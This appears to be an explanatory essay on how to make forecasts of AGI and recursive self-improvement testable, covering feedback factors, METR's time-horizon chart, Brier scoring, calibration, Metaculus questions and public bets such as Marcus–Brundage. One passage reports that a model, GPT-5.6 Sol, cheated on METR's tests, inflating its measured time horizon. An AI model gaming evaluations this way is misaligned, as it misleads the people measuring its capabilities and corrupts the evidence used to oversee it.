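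Whether early events can test a claim about recursive self-improvement depends on which mechanism the claim means. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs become inputs to its successor, from a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI is enough to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. AI has had feedback loops for a long time, as have most technologies, so observing one does not support any side of the dispute. The paper derives the conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration from elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. It criticises the assumption that fully automating AI research would be sufficient for such an acceleration.

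*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the condition for compounding improvements as a single number that must be above 1, like the reproduction number epidemiologists use for infections. The number measures the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which further progress gets harder. Häggström had said nobody knew this quantity.

The amount of further improvement that each AI improvement produces is hard to read off a chart of progress. Suppose a one-point improvement leads to a further 0.9 points in the next generation of AI, 0.81 in the one after, and so on. The total never exceeds ten points. If the factor is 1.1 instead of 0.9, the total grows without limit. But by the fifth generation, two years later if each new one takes six months, the totals are only 4.1 and 6.1. The factor can therefore pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress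 can also be fast while the factor is below 1, for instance because companies are spending more.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI that doubles the rate of progress, achieving two years' worth in one. The most concrete test available is whether such a doubling lasts. Twofold is well inside the range that METR's November study gave for the speed-up at Anthropic, so the study doesn't show whether the company's models have reached the threshold. Reaching it wouldn't prove that the feedback loop sustains itself either. Even if AI's help with research caused most of the speed-up, as METR thinks, Anthropic also had growing computing power and a large human staff. The cleanest experiment would hold both constant and check whether progress keeps accelerating, but no company has a commercial reason to try it.

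Confirming that AI progress is accelerating would not settle when superintelligence will arrive. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth which reaches infinity on a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It draws attention to growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date. For example, a quantity equal to 2 raised to the power *t*² goes from 2 in year 1 to 16, 512 and 65,536 in the next three years. The length of each cycle of the feedback loop also matters, since a strong loop with slow cycles may take years to have a visible effect.

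Ramez Naam compared OpenAI's workplace figures with forecasts from METR's chart and found that the figures fell short between June and October 2026. If AI were already greatly speeding up its own improvement, we would expect the figures to match or beat the forecasts. But his result counts more against the forecast speed than against a self-improvement loop, because a weak loop could still exist with a slower trend, and four months is less than one development cycle for some models.

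| Measure | What would count against a strong loop | Who holds the data | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's twofold threshold | Progress stays well below double its old rate while AI does more and more of the research | Anthropic | METR's report, from which Anthropic removed confidential evidence |
| Strength of the loop, as in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* | Each improvement leads to less than one more of the same size | Companies that know their own staffing, computing and development cycles | The equations, but few of the numbers that go into them |
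| Naam's comparison | Tasks that AI completes at work lengthen more slowly than forecast | OpenAI and Google | His arithmetic, but not the companies' records |

In all three cases the companies hold the data and have the most to gain from a particular answer, though which answer can depend on the audience. A company may want investors to believe that its models are improving themselves and regulators to believe that they aren't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the automation of AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains, and says that outsiders' estimates from indirect signals would be "far less reliable" than the companies' own monitoring. It suggests that companies might have to agree on common measurements, since none of them wants to be the only one publishing such figures.

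The RAND report also proposes that people who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion by 2030 should, in turn, expect progress to speed up soon after AI takes over most of the research, even after accounting for growth in computing power. If AI did most of the research for two years and progress stayed at its old pace, that would be strong evidence against their forecast. It would be much weaker evidence against someone who expects superintelligence in the 2040s from a steady trend, because that forecast doesn't depend on AI speeding up its own development.

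## What a checkable forecast has to state

Critics can hold forecasters to an early result like that only if the forecasters said beforehand that it would count. Most public predictions of superintelligence leave this out, along with much else. On 31 August 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* lists the kinds of work he reportedly meant, which include law, accounting and scientific modelling but nothing that involves moving physical objects. The prediction has a date and a scope, but Musk didn't say how anyone would test whether a machine was a superhuman accountant, or who would decide.

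Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compares this with Musk's April 2024 guess that an AI smarter than any one human would exist around the end of 2025. Marcus thinks it is the same prediction with a later date, though the wording has changed too. The deadline was 20 months away in 2024 and 16 months away in 2026. Marcus says he offered to bet a million dollars against each prediction and that Musk never replied.

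### Six things to write down

| What the forecaster should state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| What would count as the event | People watch the same machine and disagree about whether the prediction came true |
| A date, or a probability for each of several dates | No length of wait counts against the forecast |
| Resolution criteria and a named judge | The forecaster marks the forecast after seeing the result |
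| The conditions assumed | A believer can blame a failure on a condition that nobody had mentioned |
| Early observations that would lower the forecaster's confidence | Nobody learns anything before the deadline |
| A dated public record of revisions | Old forecasts drop out of sight, and people compare only the newest with events |

A forecast can include a number and still leave the outcome vague. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying he is "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI. The figure is a share of a distance that nobody has measured, though it looks like a probability. In the same article Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, says AGI has already arrived, by which he means an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He gives 100,000 such agents no chance of building another Nvidia. Huang's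 definition is modest, but people can check whether it has been met and see how far it falls short of superintelligence.

A forecaster also has to say which stage of the event the date refers to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside a company, from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

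People also have to be able to check a forecast's conditions. "Assuming no war interrupts the supply of advanced chips" is a useful condition because everyone will know whether it held, but a forecaster could use "assuming progress continues" to excuse any failure.

The RAND report expresses caution about early observations that would automatically trigger a response. AI systems have passed professional exams and saturated tests that were meant to last for years, and governments did not change policy much after any one of these. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives. That is a good reason for governments not to commit to a response in advance, but a forecaster can state in advance how much an observation would change their forecast, because only the forecaster has to act on it. For example, a forecaster might write, "If no system has finished a month-long engineering project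 by the end of 2028, I will lower my figure for 2034 from 45 to 30 per cent."

The AI Futures Project has kept a good record of its revisions. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that after grading *AI 2027* in February 2026, its authors moved their estimate of AGI's likely arrival to between 2029 and 2032. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions its author made in January. By early March, her forecast of time horizons already looked too cautious. Grading your own forecasts can be hard even when you are willing to be wrong. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. In the summer she decided that this prediction had clearly failed, but then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

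### Six more for a chart

Someone who supports a forecast with a chart should also:

- publish the data and the code, so that other people can redraw it
- fix the metric, and the rule for which systems count, before the next point arrives
- show rival curves beside the preferred one
- draw a forecast interval and say which uncertainties it leaves out
- hold back the latest points, fit the curve to the rest, and report the error
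- justify the label on the threshold

METR deserves credit for publishing the results of its tests. This let Nguyen and Fithian find the flat stretch in its scale and let Ge and colleagues fit a sigmoid to its points. Ge and colleagues, who also published their code, complained that METR's paper had compared its exponential in detail only with a linear and a hyperbolic curve and had discussed other shapes informally in an appendix. If the chart had also shown a sigmoid, readers would have understood sooner how little they could infer from the data about the next few years.

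Fixing the rules early matters most when a result is surprising. METR had to decide how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, and the model's estimated time horizon was either 11 hours or more than 270, depending on that decision. Anyone who makes such a decision after seeing both numbers will face suspicion, even if their reasoning is honest.

Testing a trend line on data points held back from the fit takes little work, but few people do it. METR reported an R² of 0.98 for its exponential, but calculated it on the same points it used to fit the line. A harder test is to fit the line to 10 of the 15 record-setting systems that Ge and colleagues used, leaving out the five from 2025. A rough fit on METR's original figures gives a doubling time of about seven months and predicts a time horizon of about an hour for GPT-5. METR measured 2 hours and 18 minutes. The line is too low for all five held-back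 systems, by factors of roughly 1.5 to 2.2. By the end of 2025, a forecaster who ran this test would have seen that the seven-month rate was too slow.

The label a forecast gives to a threshold is the hardest part to justify, because no system has reached the threshold yet. A forecaster can still test the label at a lower point on the trend. For example, before labelling a one-month time horizon "automated researcher", they could check whether systems with a one-day horizon can do a day of a researcher's work.

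### Marking a probability

If a forecast is a probability, it needs a scoring rule. Moss compared his four curves by their Brier scores, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, on which lower is better. For a single forecast of probability *p*, the formula is:

score = (*p* − outcome)²

A forecaster who gives 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens (an outcome of 1) and 0.49 if it doesn't (an outcome of 0).

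The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is *q* but announces *p*. The score she should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Suppose a forecast is scored by the squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so that lower scores are better. A forecaster who announces probability *p* but believes *q* expects a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The last term doesn't depend on what she announces, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If she believes 70 per cent and says so, she expects 0.21. If she says 100 per cent, she expects 0.30. Without the squaring, she would expect 0.42 for saying 70 per cent and 0.30 for saying 100 per cent, so a forecaster who wanted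 a good score would always claim to be certain.

Suppose Dana expects fast progress in AI and Emil expects slow progress. Each year they estimate the probability that the longest time horizon on METR's chart will grow at least fivefold. Dana always says 80 per cent and Emil always says 30.

| Year | Fivefold growth? | Dana's score | Emil's score | Better total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 | Dana |
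| 2 | No | 0.64 | 0.09 | Emil |
| 3 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 | Dana |
| 4 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 | Dana |
| 5 | No | 0.64 | 0.09 | Dana |
| Average | | 0.28 | 0.33 | |

Dana looks far better after one year, Emil is ahead after two, and Dana is slightly ahead over all five. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.5 to 1 in her favour, so someone who began with equal confidence in both views should now give hers about 61 per cent. A forecaster who said 50 per cent every year would have averaged a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than either of theirs.

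The worse forecaster can easily win by luck. If Emil is right and the chance is 30 per cent each year, Dana still has a 30 per cent chance of the better score after one question, about 16 per cent after five and 5 per cent after ten. These figures assume that the years are independent, but an investment boom or a chip shortage could easily affect several years in a row. At one question a year, Dana and Emil would need at least a decade for a reliable result, so they would do better to agree on ten different questions for next year.

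### Calibration and long waits

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Checking this takes a lot of forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 20 forecasts at 70 per cent will usually get between 10 and 18 of them right. Somebody whose real success rate was 60 per cent would get 12 right on average, so 20 forecasts aren't enough to tell the two apart.

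Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but never helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A calibrated forecaster who can also tell wet days from dry ones gets a better Brier score.

Questions that resolve within months build a track record quickly. For *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), Metaculus scored 173 AI programs on 297 questions that resolved between January and May 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The best human forecasters did better than the programs.

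Long lead times make this impossible. If a forecaster makes five ten-year forecasts a year from 2026, each at 70 per cent, she won't have 20 results until the end of 2039. By then the technology and her methods will have changed. The arrival of superintelligence is also a single event, so even a perfect record on other ten-year questions would be only indirect evidence about her date for it.

The obvious substitute for a record on long-term questions is a record on short-term questions about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters predicted benchmark scores. Both groups badly underestimated progress at first. By the second year the AI experts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters were still guessing too low. So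 feedback helped at least one group within two years, though nobody knows whether the improvement carries over to a question about 2035.

### "A few thousand days", line by line

Altman's September 2024 sentence shows how much a forecaster has to add to make a claim checkable. The percentages in the table are invented, since only Altman could supply his own.

| Altman's words | What they leave open | A checkable version |
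|---|---|---|
| "It is possible that" | Any probability above zero | "I give the probabilities below." |
| "we will have" | Whether one laboratory has it or everybody uses it | "Any developer has run such a system, and outside judges have tested it." |
| "superintelligence" | Which tasks, and how much better than people | "In at least 18 of 20 fields that I list today, specialists who don't know which is which clearly prefer its work to that of the leading human experts." |
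| "in a few thousand days" | Any date from 2030 to 2038, or later | "20 per cent by the end of 2030, 45 per cent by the end of 2034, 65 per cent by the end of 2038." |
| "it may take longer" | A delay of any length | "25 per cent for the years 2039 to 2100." |
| "but I'm confident we'll get there" | No deadline | "That makes 90 per cent by the end of 2100, and 10 per cent for later or never." |

He would also need to add some details that the original lacks. He would have to name the judges, cap the cost of each attempt, and state a condition, such as that no government bans large training runs. He would also have to name an early result that would lower the figure for 2034, and promise to publish an update every September, with the old figures left in place.

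If 2030 ended without superintelligence, the 20 per cent forecast would score 0.04 and a rival's 60 per cent forecast would score 0.36. The three deadlines wouldn't be separate tests, though, because superintelligence arriving in 2029 would meet all three.

The rewritten claim covers less than "nearly every intellectual task", since a machine could pass in 18 of the 20 fields and still be helpless in a hospital or a negotiation. Specialists may also be unable to judge work far beyond their own, which is what a superintelligence should produce. The percentages may be more precise than Altman's own view. He may have meant only that superintelligence soon is not ruled out, in which case the table attributes to him a forecast he never made.

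His original sentence is short and memorable, and it suits an essay about hope for the future, but it is no use to someone deciding whether to build a power station. Readers who want a forecast they can use for that kind of decision have to ask for one.

### Metaculus and the forecasting panels

Several groups already apply such rules. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* opened in August 2020 and is due to close on 24 December 2199. Its rules appear on a Manifold betting page of the same name, which copies the question. A single unified system must meet every condition, and at least some humans must be able to meet each one. The system must reliably pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test, in which judges can send it text, images and audio and try to expose it as a machine. The other conditions include assembling a detailed model car from instructions and reaching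 set scores on tests of knowledge and programming.

In a related Metaculus question, a machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the people taking part. Metaculus's administrators make the final decision. The definitions are long and a little odd, but two strangers could apply them and usually agree.

Metaculus also keeps every past forecast, so anyone can see how the crowd's view has changed. According to the RAND report, the crowd's median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2020. In February 2025 it was April 2030, with the middle half of the forecasts running from October 2026 to April 2038. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed October 2032. But no forecaster will get a score on the question until AGI exists or the 22nd century ends.

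The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys the same experts repeatedly, asked them in 2025 how likely it was that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 81 per cent and another quarter said 30 per cent. The Clay Mathematics Institute is an unusually good judge for this question because it decides whether a solution earns its million-dollar prize.

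For AGI, the institute relies on the panel's own judgement of whether it exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median estimate of an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. A panel can deal with cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, but it can also change its mind about what the words mean, and its members have an interest in defending their published forecasts.

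### Bets and named opponents

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks in the bet that Marcus and Miles Brundage made on 30 December 2024. Ordinary adults can do four of them, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours. Others need experts, such as writing a persuasive legal brief without invented cases. The hardest are producing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel.

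If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even. Eight is also harder to reach than it sounds, because failing the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks would leave AI with at most seven.

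A panel of judges chosen by Marcus and Brundage will decide the outcome, with "broad discretion" and months to deliberate if necessary. The judges are to ask whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, and not to count it as failed merely because nobody has tried it. That rule is sensible, since few companies have a reason to write an Oscar-worthy screenplay by machine, but it requires the judges to rule on something that hasn't happened. Marcus and Brundage have also softened one task since they published it. It now requires a machine to translate 20 mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, using only theorems in existing libraries or close to them.

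The bet is still open. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning. By Marcus's own count in summer 2026, AI could do at most two of the ten tasks. Both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity and some reputation.

Economists and AI researchers agreed on precise terms for a bet in August 2026. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per person rises by at least 15 per cent within a year, by the end of 2033. The four-to-one odds imply that MacAskill's side thinks the chance of this is above 20 per cent and Moll's side thinks it is below.

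Nearly every clause of the bet prevents a later argument. The bettors named the official data series. They measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession won't count, and they count only humans in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. If the first figure falls between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent, they wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions can't change the result. But they haven't chosen an arbiter for disputes or put any money aside, so they are relying on one another's honour.

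People who ask others for testable claims also risk being proved wrong when they bet. In 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who later accused Yudkowsky and Soares of telling unfalsifiable stories, published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They offered even odds that at most one of a list of events would happen before 2026. The list included a score above 80 per cent on every part of a broad knowledge test, a training run costing $1 billion, and a robot that could empty a dishwasher at close to human speed without breaking anything. By February 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put their chance of winning at 8 per cent.

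In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and say beforehand what each result would mean. Christiano and Yudkowsky did this informally over AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the Forecasting Research Institute did it at length with participants who were sceptical of AI risk and others who were worried about it.

| Method | Who writes the rules | Who decides | Main weakness |
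|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus questions | Users and staff, in public | The site's administrators | No score on AGI until it arrives |
| Forecasting Research Institute panels | The institute | The institute, an outside body, or the panel | Opinions still differ widely among people with the same information |
| Public bets | The two sides | Official statistics or agreed judges | Few people bet, and they choose themselves |
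| Adversarial collaboration | Opponents together | Whoever the opponents agree on | Weeks of work may bring their views little closer |

Good judging is the easiest part of a forecast to neglect. In the First Proof project, mathematicians set AI systems ten research problems. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the systems solved at least six in the first round, but there was no formal grading, some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it wasn't always clear how much a human had helped. Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026) describes a fuller procedure that a forecaster could adopt. The organisers recruited referees to grade the solutions blind, fixed four grades in advance, from "essentially flawless" to rejected, and promised to publish the referees' reports.

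### What forecasters of AGI still lack

The RAND report finds that the models behind many AGI forecasts have had little independent checking. One person or team usually builds each model, and outsiders have not systematically reproduced the results, looked for coding errors or tried other assumptions. The best-known model, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors, estimates the computing power needed for AGI partly from that of the brain, but expert estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many powers of ten. The report contrasts this lack of checking with climate science, where rival groups have tested one another's models for decades.

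It recommends that independent teams replicate the main models, build competing models with different structures, and publish a comparison of everyone's assumptions. It also calls for frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with standard wording, to find out who forecasts well. One precedent is the tournament on world events that an American intelligence agency ran between 2011 and 2015, which identified people who consistently beat the baselines.

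These are good proposals, and the tournaments would give forecasters many more results than Dana and Emil's yearly question. But according to the report, nobody has worked out how much weight a good 24-month record should carry in a forecast for 2040. Most of what it proposes also won't be ready in time if AGI arrives within a few years.

### When precision goes wrong

Strict criteria can still measure the wrong thing. The creator of the Manifold question *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worried that a rigid system, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might meet Metaculus's criteria. Traders gave a 76 per cent chance that the system that met them would not really be AGI, but there were only seven traders.

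Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) ran into the same problem in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, and they acknowledge that good criteria are hard to find. They define a crash by the end of 2026 as any two of three events: OpenAI's annual revenue falling below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion in a quarter. Nvidia reported $89 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, so its sales would have to fall by 90 per cent to count. AI share prices could halve, which most people would call a crash, without meeting any of the three conditions.

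Judges with discretion, like those Marcus and Brundage chose, can avoid absurd results, but the bettors know less about what they are betting on. A forecaster can instead keep a narrow test and say how much a "yes" would change their view of the wider claim, as people do with conditional questions.

Another objection is that a published test becomes a target, and a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it (Goodhart's law). When researchers hid one answer option in questions from a popular knowledge test, GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that it had seen the test in training. OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its results.

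The RAND report favours secret questions and tests that change every month. That conflicts with the advice to fix the metric in advance, since a new set of questions may be easier or harder than the last. Forecasters can avoid this conflict by fixing the procedure for writing the questions in advance and waiting until the deadline to write them.

Nobody could collect on a bet that AI will kill everybody. Bets on when superintelligence will arrive mostly avoid this problem, but a long wait still weakens the incentive, so Barnett and Besiroglu offered to split their bet into a series of two-year contracts. For bets on extinction, people have tried paying in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky was in effect borrowing at about 5.5 per cent a year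 above inflation, and many people would borrow at that rate without expecting the world to end.
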